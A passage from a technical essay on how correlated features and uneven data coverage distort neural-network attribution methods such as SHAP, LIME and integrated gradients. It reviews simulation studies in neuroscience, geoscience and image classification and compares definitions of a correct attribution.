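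The next table varies the number of inputs in the cells. "Matching" means (0,0) or (1,1), and "mixed" means (0,1) or (1,0). The last column uses weights limited so that the effective sample size never falls below 25% of the actual sample size.

| Inputs in each matching cell, each mixed cell | Weights | Effective share | Means without weights | Means with full weights | Means with limited weights |
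|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 100 | 0.625 and 2.5 | 64% | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 490, 10 | 0.51 and 25 | 8% | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.26, 0.74 |
| 500, 0 | 0.5 for all | 100% | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

With 490 inputs of each matching type and 10 of each mixed type, dividing by coverage gives the 20 mixed inputs half of the total weight, and each counts 49 times as much as a matching input. One mislabelled mixed input could noticeably shift the result.

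A network always gives the same output for the same input, so the weighted means would still be exact if it used only these two features. Real networks use many other features, and the variation they cause acts as noise. If that noise had a standard deviation of 1, each weighted mean would have a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.045 for a plain mean over 500 inputs.

The usual way to limit the damage is to cap the largest weights, and the bias then returns. Suppose we cap the larger weight in the running example at 1.25 and leave the smaller one at 0.625. When the second feature is 1, the weighted mean is

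$$\frac{100\cdot1.25\cdot0+400\cdot0.625\cdot1}{100\cdot1.25+400\cdot0.625}=\frac{250}{375}\approx0.67$$

and when it is 0 the mean is 0.33. The effective share has gone up from 64% to 90%, but more than half of the original gap of 0.6 is back.

Fröhlich and colleagues instead spread the excess weight evenly over the remaining inputs. They choose the cap that raises the effective share to a set minimum, which was 25% for their forests and 20% for their neural network. This changes nothing in the running example, where the effective share is already 64%. With 490 and 10 inputs, it cuts the larger weight from 25 to about 13. The means become 0.26 and 0.74, so the ignored feature keeps about half of its false effect.

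The problem can be worse with continuous features. For two normally distributed features with a positive correlation, the average squared weight is finite only if the correlation is below 0.5. Above that, the squared weights grow faster than the unusual combinations become rare, and the effective share shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. In the forest simulations by Fröhlich and colleagues, the other features predicted each of the six correlated features with a correlation of about 0.9 or more, well above this limit. The minimum share must have severely limited the weights in these simulations. This may be why, with 5,000 data points and a target that was a sum including the first two features, weighting fixed the rankings only partly for continuous features but almost completely for discrete ones.

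Fröhlich and colleagues also measured the trade-off directly. They trained weighted forests with minimum shares between 1% and 80%, using 200 simulated datasets per setting. Each dataset had 1,000 data points and ten features, and the target was the sum of the first two features plus noise. Lowering the minimum made the importance scores much better at separating the two real features from the rest, but made predictions on new data slightly worse. They call this an interpretation-prediction trade-off and compare it with the bias-variance trade-off.

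The curve somewhat understates how much small effective samples would hurt other uses. Its measure of interpretation counts only whether the real features rank above the irrelevant ones, and noisy scores can still get that order right. Estimating the size of an effect takes more precision. For some purposes, the curve may also overstate the loss in predictive accuracy, because the new data had the same correlations as the training data. A forest that relies on a stand-in for a real feature loses little accuracy on such data.

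Weighting cannot correct for an empty cell. In the last row of the table, the mixed cells contain no inputs, so their weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. All the other inputs get a weight of 0.5. Because these weights are equal, Kish's formula gives an effective share of 100%, even though the means stay at 0 and 1, the same as without weighting.

A large effective sample is therefore no evidence that the weights have worked. The average weight is a better warning sign here. It should be close to 1 but is 0.5, because half of the combinations that independent features would produce are missing.

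### Dividing by how often a feature is active

Researchers also divide by coverage when they rank features by importance. They add up a feature's effects over a dataset and divide by the number of inputs on which it is active. Dividing can reverse the ranking, as it did with the watermark and the horse's mane, even if the features are independent and every average is exact.

This example compares two internal features of a network on 1,000 inputs. Feature A is active on 20 of them, and removing it changes the output by 6 each time. Feature B is active on 600, and removing it changes the output by 0.5 each time.

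| | Inputs where active | Effect on each | Total effect | Total divided by 1,000 | Total divided by active inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 20 | 6 | 120 | 0.12 | 6 |
| Feature B | 600 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

B ranks higher by total effect, but A ranks higher by effect per active input. The ranking reverses whenever the rarer feature is stronger per active input, here by a factor of 12, but the other feature is active more often by a larger factor, here 30.

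Neither ranking is biased. An engineer who wants to delete one feature while changing the network's outputs as little as possible on average should delete A. Someone investigating a decision on which both features were active should look at A first. It is a mistake to divide by coverage and still describe the result as how much the network relies on the feature overall.

There is a good argument for dividing by coverage if the make-up of the dataset is arbitrary. Suppose the dataset had happened to include 60 inputs with feature A instead of 20. A's total effect would be 360, more than B's, although the network is the same, but its effect per active input would still be 6.

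But that stability depends on a clear rule for when a feature counts as active. If A were also faintly active on another 180 inputs, changing the output by 0.01 on each, its total would rise only from 120 to 121.8. Its average would drop from 6 to 0.61, because the divisor would now be 200. A researcher can therefore change the score about tenfold by moving the activity threshold, without changing the network.

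Ranking features by effect per active input also brings back the problem of thin bins. Features that are active on only a handful of inputs have the noisiest averages, so a list of the strongest among thousands will tend to fill with rare features whose average effects are large by chance.

### Simulated neurons on real movements

These errors are easy to produce in invented tables. To find out how much they matter in practice, neuroscientists simulate neurons with known tuning on the recorded behaviour of real animals, so that coverage is as uneven as in an actual experiment.

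Cohen and colleagues ran such a test on the path of one goldfish that had covered its tank unevenly. They simulated 500 neurons whose firing decreased along the tank's vertical axis, 500 whose firing increased, and 500 that fired at about the same rate everywhere. They corrected for the time the fish spent in each place, then compared each neuron's map with the maps from 5,000 shuffled versions of its spikes. The analysis classified 499 of the first group, 498 of the second, and none of the third as spatial.

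The shuffled spikes contribute a lot to this success. They fall on the same uneven path, so chance inflates their spatial information scores too, and a flat neuron has no advantage over them. The test was also fairly easy, because it only had to detect whether a neuron responded to position. Cohen and colleagues used simulated neurons to check a procedure for recognising the shape of the response. The procedure missed 36 of 500 neurons with gradual tuning, and wrongly accepted 4 of 500 with a local bump near a wall and 7 of 500 with no tuning.

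In *Egocentric and allocentric representations in auditory cortex*, Town, Brimijoin and Bizley (2017) tested whether neurons in ferrets respond to where a sound is relative to the head or relative to the room. Ferrets explored an arena for water while speakers around its front half played clicks in pseudo-random order. The animals preferred to face the front, so a sound on a ferret's right was usually on the right of the room as well. On average, a sound's angle relative to the head explained about a quarter of the variance in its angle relative to the room.

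Town and colleagues simulated one neuron that responded only to the angle relative to the head and another that responded only to the angle in the room. When head directions were evenly spread, each neuron's tuning curve was flat for the other angle. With the ferrets' real movements, each neuron seemed to respond to both angles. This false tuning was stronger in sessions where the animal had looked around less, and the spread of its head directions accounted for 56% of the variation between sessions for one simulated neuron and 62% for the other.

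The error formula explains why the correction worked in the goldfish simulation but not in the ferret one. In the goldfish simulation, firing depended only on position, so the brackets added up to zero even if other variables, such as swimming direction, were correlated with position. In the ferret simulation, firing depended on one angle while the analysis grouped it by another, correlated one, as in the example that gave 0.2 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of clicks from each speaker could not remove the bias, because the speakers had presumably all played about equally often. The goldfish test is therefore good evidence that a coverage correction works when only one variable matters, but it did not test the correction with two. Cohen and colleagues faced that problem in their real recordings, where some neurons seemed to respond to swimming direction as well as position. The researchers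 could not confidently separate this apparent response to direction from the effects of other aspects of the fish's behaviour.

Town and colleagues used the simulations to predict how much false tuning each session's head movements would produce, rather than trying to remove the bias. They counted a real neuron as responding to an angle only if its tuning exceeded that prediction. Of 92 neurons, 87 passed for the angle relative to the head and 19 for the angle in the room, including 14 that passed for both. With a stricter threshold to allow for 92 separate tests, the numbers fell to 69 and 6, and none passed for both. The other 17 passed for neither, so the stricter threshold may well have discarded some real effects.

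Researchers can also avoid the false tuning in the analysis itself. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) studied monkeys choosing between two drinks. Coloured bars showed how sweet each drink was and how likely the monkey was to receive it. Orbitofrontal neurons seemed to respond to the value of whichever bar the monkey was looking at. But monkeys tend to look first at the better bars, so a neuron that responded to value regardless of gaze might have produced the same pattern.

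Perkins and Rich simulated six types of neuron whose firing did not depend on gaze, 365 of each, using the monkeys' real choices and eye movements. Fewer than 1.5% of each type appeared to respond to gaze, about the false positive rate expected at their 1% significance threshold. The correlation was still in the data, but it did no harm because the analysis first fitted each neuron's firing to the sweetness and probability of the chosen and rejected drinks, then looked for effects of gaze only in the variation this fit left unexplained. The result held even for simulated neurons that responded to the better sweetness on offer, which the first step included only indirectly.

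Analysing the values of the drinks first can hide part of a real gaze effect, which the simulations could not show because none of the simulated neurons responded to gaze. The first step removes everything the values could explain, including any part that was really due to gaze. In the running example, suppose the network outputs the second feature, and we remove whatever the first can explain before we look at the second. The first feature's fitted slope is 0.6, so the remaining gap in output between the second feature's two values is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, although its true effect is 1. This kind of analysis guards well against false effects but underestimates real ones, especially when the variables are strongly correlated.

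## Whether the error lies in the method or in the trained network

An attribution may look wrong because the method is inaccurate or because the network actually learned something unexpected. A better method helps only in the first case. In the second, it would confirm the odd result, and the researcher would need different data or training.

Perfectly correlated features make the second case easy to produce. With 500 training inputs at (0,0), 500 at (1,1) and none in the mixed cells, networks that output the first feature, the second or their mean make the same predictions on these inputs. Conditional attribution gives the same result for all three networks. At (1,1), marginal attribution gives 0.5 to whichever feature the network outputs and 0 to the other, or 0.25 to each if the network outputs their mean.

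Suppose the label equals the first feature, but training produces a network that outputs the second. Marginal attribution then gives all the credit to the second feature, even though it did not produce the label. This correctly describes the network, although someone who knew how the labels were made would probably blame the attribution method.

Training does not favour any one of these networks over the others. The simplest one outputs $w_1$ times the first feature plus $w_2$ times the second. The two features are equal in every training input, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the marginal attributions at (1,1) are 0.35 and 0.15. Starting weights with a different difference between them would give different attributions but the same predictions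 on the training inputs.

Near duplicates leave almost as much freedom as exact ones. Let two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation *r*, and let the label equal the first. A network that outputs the second feature explains this share of the label's variance:

$$R^2=1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1-x_2)^2\bigr]=1-2(1-r)=2r-1$$

When the correlation between the features is 0.995, the network has an R² of 0.99 without using the feature that produced the label. If we test it on data where the features are independent, its R² drops to −1. This check needs no attribution method, and Fröhlich and colleagues used a version of it on their forests. But it requires correct labels for unusual combinations of features, which researchers rarely have outside a simulation.

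### Sea-surface maps with a known answer

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to separate the two causes, using simulated maps of the ocean. From real records of sea-surface temperature, they measured how temperatures in the 460 ocean cells of a coarse grid vary together, then drew artificial maps from a normal distribution with the same correlations.

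To strengthen the correlations, they repeatedly mixed the correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, using weights from 0.1 to 0.9, which gave nine datasets. If we follow the formula as written, two initially uncorrelated cells have a correlation of 0.85 in the fifth dataset, 0.94 in the sixth and more than 0.999 in the ninth.

The target was a sum with one term for each cell:

$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{460}C_i(x_i)$$

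Each $C_i$ is a randomly generated piecewise linear function of cell *i* alone, so the true attribution of that cell is $C_i(x_i)$, however strongly the cells are correlated.

Krell and colleagues used training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps. For each size and each of the nine correlation levels, they trained ten networks that differed only in their starting weights, 360 in all. They explained 100 training maps and 100 validation maps with SHAP and with a simpler method that multiplies each input by the network's gradient. For each map, they correlated each network's attributions with the true ones and with those from the other networks.

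Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the truth, though they had expected it to. With 1,000 training maps, agreement rose at first, perhaps because smoother maps made the task easier. But the spread in agreement grew. From the sixth dataset on, some attributions matched the truth closely and others badly, and networks with different starting weights often disagreed with each other.

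When the training data was increased to a million maps, the attributions agreed closely with the truth at every level of correlation. This is probably the best evidence that the spread came from the networks, since only the amount of training data had changed, not the attribution methods or the correlations. If correlation alone made SHAP inaccurate, SHAP should have stayed inaccurate.

Krell and colleagues rely more on tests of faithfulness, which check whether an attribution matches the network's own behaviour. One of them sets a random group *S* of 50 cells to zero, repeats this 30 times, and computes the correlation

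$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x\text{ with the cells in }S\text{ set to }0)\Bigr)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of cell *i*. The other test changes one cell at a time. Neither score fell noticeably as the correlations grew, so the researchers concluded that the methods were still describing the networks accurately and that the networks had learned different functions.

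Both tests overwrite cells without regard to their neighbours, as marginal attribution does, so they favour marginal methods, much as the loan test by Chen and colleagues did. The tests show that correlation did not make the methods worse by the marginal standard, but they could not detect a failure by any other standard.

The experiment also tested LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs around one input. Its results had practically no agreement with the truth, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. SHAP did well on the same networks, so LIME's error must come from the method rather than the networks.

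In practice nobody knows the true attributions, so Krell and colleagues suggest training several networks and comparing their explanations. In their data, the ten networks' explanations were close to the truth on the maps where they agreed. Disagreement is a good reason for caution, but networks can also agree on a wrong explanation. In the two-feature example, a penalty on large weights, a common addition to training, pushes every network towards equal weights. All the retrained networks would then agree on 0.25 and 0.25, although the label came from the first feature alone.

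### Grouping neighbouring cells

If networks differ mainly in which of several near-identical cells they use, adding up the scores of neighbouring cells should give about the same total for each network. In the opening example, the marginal scores add up to 0.5 for all three networks.

Krell and colleagues tested this with SHAP on four of the ten networks, using square blocks of cells, called superpixels, from 2 by 2 up to 8 by 8. Going from single cells to 2-by-2 blocks substantially raised the agreement with the truth, and tended to help most when the correlations were strong. The networks had therefore differed mostly in which cell they used within a small neighbourhood, rather than in which part of the ocean they used. As with the grouped scores in conditional attribution, a block's score doesn't show which cell in it matters.

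They computed the block scores in two ways, by running SHAP on whole blocks and by summing the scores of single cells, and got nearly identical results. They take this as further evidence that correlation had not distorted SHAP, because a distortion should have made the results differ.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the two calculations must agree for any network that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, whatever the correlations are. They can differ when inputs interact. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, and the method replaces missing inputs with 0. Scoring the inputs one at a time gives each 1/3, so the first two total 2/3, but scoring those two as a block gives them 1/2. The target in the ocean experiment had no interactions, so a close match mostly shows that the networks had learned a nearly additive function.

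In earlier research on a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and others did find differences between scales large enough that explanations could reverse. Their ocean networks were also fully connected, and convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels from the first layer onward, may behave differently.

### When the known answer describes only the data

Many controlled tests compare attributions with the rule that generated the data and blame the attribution method for any mismatch. A recent example is *Explainability in machine learning*, which Bank of England employees Cickovic and Serafino published on the Bank's staff blog in June 2026. They generated two datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation was about 0.20 and a few pairs were much more strongly correlated.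 In both, the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted tree model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, and compared the top of each ranking with the order of the true weights. They repeated this 500 times. With independent features, the rank correlation with the true order was close to 1. With correlated features, the median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the correlation was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

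Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the explanation methods are unreliable under realistic conditions. But the Bank experiment checks explanations against the true weights, which describe the target, and a fitted model may use the features differently. Hooker and Mentch's forests, for example, responded to a feature that had no effect on the outcome. The Bank experiment would count an accurate explanation of such a model as an error.

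The linear regression could help separate the causes. With 50,000 rows and a target that is a weighted sum, least squares should recover the weights closely unless some features are almost duplicates. A badly wrong ranking for that model would therefore suggest a fault in the method or in comparing its ranking with the weights. SHAP and permutation importance depend on how much a feature varies as well as on its weight. A feature with a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 moves the output more than one with a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so a correct method ranks it higher despite its lower weight.

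The experiment is still a useful warning to anyone who reads a model's explanation as an account of the world, because that reader is misled whether the error lies in the attribution method or in the trained network. It is much less informative for a bank that wants to know what its own model does.

### Networks with weights set by hand

One way to remove the ambiguity is to skip training. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set every network weight by hand, so they know exactly which pixels the output depends on.

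The researchers motivate this with a tiny network trained on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other had a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly, and it was still always right when shown only the shapes at the edges. When shown only the shapes in the centre, it was right half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that it ignored the centre entirely, but the test shows only that the central shapes were not enough to decide the class. Either way, a benchmark that counted both shapes as the correct explanation would have given an accurate attribution a lower score.

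In the main test, the network finds the most common of several colours in an image. It does this in steps that ordinary neural-network layers can carry out. ReLU, a standard operation, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. For whole numbers,

$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ gives a detector $I_N$ that is 1 only when *x* equals *N*. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network detects the colour (*R*, *G*, *B*) with

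$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\bigr)$$

This gives 3 − 2 = 1 if all three numbers match and 0 if only two match. Later layers add up the detections for each colour, and the colour with the highest total is the network's answer. Each pixel of that colour therefore counts equally in favour of the answer, each pixel of a competing colour counts against it, and the background has no effect. One version of the network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters.

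Zhang and colleagues score an attribution by how much of it falls on relevant pixels and how fully it covers them, combined into one number between 0 and 1. A method fails if it scores below 0.5. The failures can only come from the method or its settings:

- Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey. With a black baseline, background pixels also differ from the baseline, so the method can give them credit.
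- DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. It passed if the researchers ignored the signs and failed if they scored positive and negative pixels separately.
- LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into regions. With one of the three programs it passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6, which shows how much a verdict can depend on the threshold.

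A small mistake in a setting can ruin an explanation even when the network is simple and fully known. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a method that fails this test is not reliable for every network, but one that passes may still fail elsewhere. Because these networks are never trained, the experiment cannot show how uneven coverage changes what a network learns.

But it can imitate one consequence of training, unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers added channels that respond to any colour outside the design and connected them at random to later layers. The network still worked normally on its intended images, but changing a pixel to a new colour made its output erratic.

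They used this to examine three popular tests of faithfulness. Insertion adds pixels in order of their scores, and deletion removes them in that order. Sensitivity-N changes random groups of pixels and compares the change in output with each group's total score. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking of attribution methods and the ranking by the known truth.

| Test | Predictable on unfamiliar colours | Erratic on unfamiliar colours |
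|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Erratic behaviour made all three tests worse and made insertion useless. This matters for the ocean maps because the 50-cell test that Krell and colleagues used works in nearly the same way as Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N was the most robust of the three, so their conclusion is not seriously in doubt, but their comparison of training-set sizes is the safer argument because it doesn't depend on such a test.

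### Skewed inputs and competing explanations

Even someone who knows every weight of a correctly trained network may find several explanations of its internal features that fit equally well.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search completely. Each had two inputs and, in most tests, two hidden layers of three neurons. It learned a logical function such as XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that computes the function by itself, and then every consistent way to read its neurons as logical operations. In the algorithm-first search, they started with formulas for the function and looked for neurons that behaved like a formula's intermediate steps when the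 researchers swapped activations between inputs.

One XOR network had 85 circuits that reproduced its outputs perfectly, and each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average. Most of these explanations contradict one another. Comparing them with the network's outputs can't show which is right, because they all match.

In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues tested whether uneven training data make this worse. For each of 100 networks, they drew four random numbers and used them as the relative frequencies of the four input pairs. They measured evenness by entropy, which is 2 bits when all four pairs are equally common and lower when some are more common than others. The skewed distributions ranged from 0.8 to 2 bits. The table shows the change in each count per extra bit of entropy, estimated with a straight-line fit.

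| Count | Change per extra bit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | −326 | 0.001 |
| Readings per circuit | +1,235 | 0.029 |
| Total readings | −174,000 | 0.018 |
| Formulas that fit | −0.21 | 0.857 |
| Total placements of those formulas | −0.17 | 0.974 |

Networks trained on uneven data had more circuits and more readings overall, but the unevenness made no detectable difference to the algorithm-first search. This is some evidence that coverage affects how many explanations fit a network, and that the effect depends on the type of explanation.

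There is little reason to trust the sizes of these effects. For perfectly even data, the fitted line predicts −96 circuits (556 − 2 × 326), which is impossible, whereas networks in the paper's basic setup averaged about 52. A few very skewed cases with huge counts may have produced much of the slope. Training also stopped once the loss fell below 0.001. If rare pairs counted less in that loss, an output could be off by about 0.3 on a pair with 1% of the weight, so some networks may not have learned the function properly.

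Entropy also mixes up two things that this topic needs to keep apart. The next table shows five ways to distribute 1,000 inputs.

| Inputs at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Entropy in bits | Correlation | Inputs where the features differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 2.00 | 0 | 500 |
| 450, 50, 450, 50 | 1.47 | 0 | 500 |
| 450, 50, 50, 450 | 1.47 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 400, 100, 100, 400 | 1.72 | 0.6 | 200 |
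| 864, 36, 36, 64 | 0.78 | 0.6 | 72 |

The second and third rows are equally uneven, but the features are independent in one and strongly correlated in the other. Random frequencies produce both kinds of distribution, so the experiment doesn't show whether unevenness or correlation caused the extra circuits. In the ocean maps, every cell kept the same distribution throughout, which rules out rare values as the cause. But in a normal distribution, stronger correlation always makes unusual combinations rarer, so the maps can't separate the effects of correlation and rare combinations.

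An experiment could separate the effects of correlation and coverage by training networks on data like the last two rows, where the correlation is 0.6 in both but coverage is much less even in one. No experiment in this section does this. There is reason to expect a difference, because a network that used the wrong feature would make 200 errors on the more even data and only 72 on the less even data. A researcher therefore can't judge how well the data can separate two features from the correlation coefficient alone.

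### Conditions for recovering the true map

Researchers can train a network so that its explanation has to be correct, instead of looking for a better explanation of an existing network. *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible under certain conditions. Its method, xCEBRA, is meant for recordings of many neurons over time, so the "true map" here shows which hidden factors, such as an animal's position, affect which recorded neurons.

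In the simplest case, two neurons both copy one factor *z*. A network can estimate *z* using the first neuron, the second or their mean, as in the opening example. Its gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½), and only the last shows that both neurons carry the factor. xCEBRA adds a penalty on the size of the gradients. The sum of their squares is 1 for the first two networks and ½ for the third, so the penalty selects the mean.

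The general proof follows the same idea. Let *g* be the process that turns factors into neural activity, and *f* the network that estimates the factors. A matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian and written *J*, describes how each output of a function changes with each input. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training recovers each group of factors up to a linear change within the group, so $f(g(z))=Bz$, where *B* does not mix groups.
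2. Differentiating both sides gives $J_f J_g=B$.
3. Many matrices $J_f$ satisfy this equation when there are more neurons than factors. The penalty selects the smallest.
4. The pseudo-inverse of that matrix, a generalised form of the inverse, is $J_f^{+}=J_gB^{-1}$. It shows no connection between a neuron and a group of factors exactly where none exists.

In the two-neuron case, the pseudo-inverse of (½, ½) is a column with two entries of 1, which matches how the neurons depend on *z*.

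The first step assumes that different factor values never produce the same neural activity, that the groups of factors change independently of one another, and that the factors cover their range without gaps. The proof also relies on an earlier result that assumes uniform coverage. Together, these strong assumptions exclude rare values, rare combinations and empty cells.

We can see why uniform coverage matters from the way the network trains. Contrastive learning teaches it to distinguish pairs of moments that belong together from random pairs. The best possible score for a moment *x* and a candidate partner *y* is

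$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y)}+C(x)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y)+C(x)$$

where *p* describes how the factors move from one moment to the next, *q*(*y*) is how common *y* is among the random comparisons, and *C* depends on *x* alone. With uniform coverage, log *q*(*y*) is a constant, and the score depends only on how the factors move. If the animal rarely visits one corner, the term is different there, and the network has to distort its map of the factors to fit it. In principle, researchers could draw the comparisons evenly across positions, but they cannot do this for a factor that nobody measured.

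Schneider and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal with 400 neurons. Half responded to position and the rest to speed or head direction. The table gives the probability that an attribution method ranked a randomly chosen position neuron above one of the others. Chance is 50%. The penalty applies to the network's gradients.

| Attribution method | Standard training | Standard training with penalty | Contrastive training with penalty |
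|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one neuron at a time | 45.8 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| Shapley values, shuffled replacements | 61.1 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 62.2 | 96.3 |
| Plain gradient | 63.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Pseudo-inverse of the gradients | 68.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The errors came from both the networks and the methods. Removing neurons one at a time performed no better than chance on networks with standard training but almost perfectly once the penalty was added, so most of that error came from the networks. However, on networks trained with the same penalty, integrated gradients scored only 62.2 while the plain gradient scored 100, and training cannot explain that difference. In a separate set of simulations, the penalty by itself accounted for about 19 times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of attribution method, although the two also interacted.

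Redundant neurons probably explain much of the penalty's effect. The 100 speed neurons carry nearly the same signal, so a network that estimates position can give some of them positive weights and others negative weights that cancel out. These weights barely affect its predictions, so standard training does little to remove them. An attribution method that credits those neurons describes the network correctly, even though the neurons carry no information about position.

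The simulated animal's movements were probably not perfectly uniform or independent of its speed and direction, particularly near the walls, so the high scores suggest that the method tolerates some departure from the proof's conditions. The simulation did not vary coverage, so it doesn't show how uneven the movements could become before recovery fails.

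## What counts as a correct attribution in a controlled test

Two controlled tests can score the same attribution differently because they define the right answer differently. In some tests, a correct attribution credits the features that the model uses. In others, it credits only features that carry information about the target, the quantity that the model predicts. These definitions disagree in the running example because the second feature carries information about the target, but the network ignores it. Conversely, a model can depend on a feature that carries no information about the target by itself, which statisticians call a suppressor.

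### A microphone that records only noise

Suppose a model has to estimate the level of someone's speech in a car. A microphone near the speaker picks up the speech *s* plus the engine noise *e*. A microphone under the bonnet picks up only the noise. Speech and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear model subtracts one reading from the other:

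$$x_{\text{speaker}}-x_{\text{engine}}=(s+e)-e=s$$

This estimate is perfect. With only the speaker microphone, a model does best by halving the reading, which explains half of the variance in *s*, and with only the engine microphone it can explain none.

In a 2014 paper on linear models in brain imaging, Stefan Haufe and co-authors argued that weights like the engine microphone's −1 are easy to misread. Similarly, a sensor in a brain scan might pick up only noise but have a large weight, and a researcher who took that weight as a sign of importance would wrongly conclude that the brain area near the sensor responds to the task. In 2022, Rick Wilming and co-authors made a statistical association with the target a necessary condition for a feature to count as important. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports that theory and experiments, including further work by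 Wilming and co-authors in 2023, suggest that popular attribution methods systematically violate this condition.

One reply is that the model does use the engine microphone. If *s* is 1 and *e* is 2, the readings are 3 and 2, and the model correctly outputs 1. Unplugging the engine microphone drops its reading to 0 and raises the output to 3.

Clark and colleagues, including Haufe and Wilming, accept that the best models have to use suppressors, but they object to what people infer from the scores. If a watermark covers part of an animal, a network may use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the picture. A high score for the watermark would then look like evidence of a shortcut, but stopping the network from using it could make its predictions worse. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) point out in *XAI-TRIS* that background pixels can play the same role, because they show how bright the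 scene is, which helps a network correct for the lighting on an object.

The two definitions give opposite answers for the suppressor and for the ignored feature in the running example. The table compares three ways of scoring these features. The activation pattern, based on Haufe's 2014 paper, is the slope from a regression of the feature on the model's output.

| Score | Ignored feature, at (1,1) | Engine microphone, at readings of 3 and 2 |
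|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Activation pattern | 0.6 | 0 |

Marginal attribution reflects how the model uses a feature, while the activation pattern reflects the information the feature carries. Conditional attribution gives both features a nonzero score, so it satisfies neither definition. The engine microphone's score is the average change in output from adding its reading in two cases. With no other reading, the output stays at 0. With a speaker reading of 3 already known, the best guess of *s* is 1.5, and adding the engine reading lowers the output to 1. The score is therefore ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1.5) = −0.25.

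In the running example, the pattern value of 0.6 equals the difference between the group means, 0.2 and 0.8. So the calculation that correctly gives the suppressor no credit under the information definition is closely related to the one that made an ignored feature look important.

The information definition also doesn't handle interactions well. Suppose the target is 1 when two features differ and 0 when they match, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither feature is associated with the target by itself, but together they determine it. We could count features that are informative in combination with others, but then the engine microphone would count too, because it improves the estimate once the speaker reading is known. To separate the two cases, we need to know how the data arose. *XAI-TRIS* includes an interaction problem like this and credits features that are associated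 with the target "by construction". This works in a simulation, but not for a real dataset whose origin isn't fully known.

The better definition depends on the purpose. A mechanic who wants to know which broken microphone would ruin the estimate should use the definition based on which inputs the model uses. A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease should not spend money on a suppressor. An auditor who relies on the information definition can miss something important. Clark and colleagues describe a model that includes race or sex only to remove their influence from predictions of reoffending. They think this may be desirable, but an auditor would probably still want to know that the model uses these columns.

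### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues tested what drives attributions by changing how often a watermark appeared with each class while keeping the underlying pictures the same. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels, and made three datasets by adding the same translucent watermark to some of the photographs.

| Dataset | Dogs with and without a watermark | Cats with and without a watermark |
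|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 3,840 and 960 | 960 and 3,840 |
| Balanced | 2,400 and 2,400 | 2,400 and 2,400 |
| No watermark | 0 and 4,800 | 0 and 4,800 |

The confounded dataset has the same proportions as the running example, so the correlation between watermark and class is 0.6. Half of the pictures in both the confounded and the balanced dataset have the watermark, so the two differ only in how often it appears with each class. The third dataset has no pictures with a watermark.

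The researchers split each dataset in five ways, with 6,720 training and 1,440 test pictures in each split, and trained five convolutional networks per split. The table shows the average AUROC as a percentage. AUROC is the probability that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
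|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

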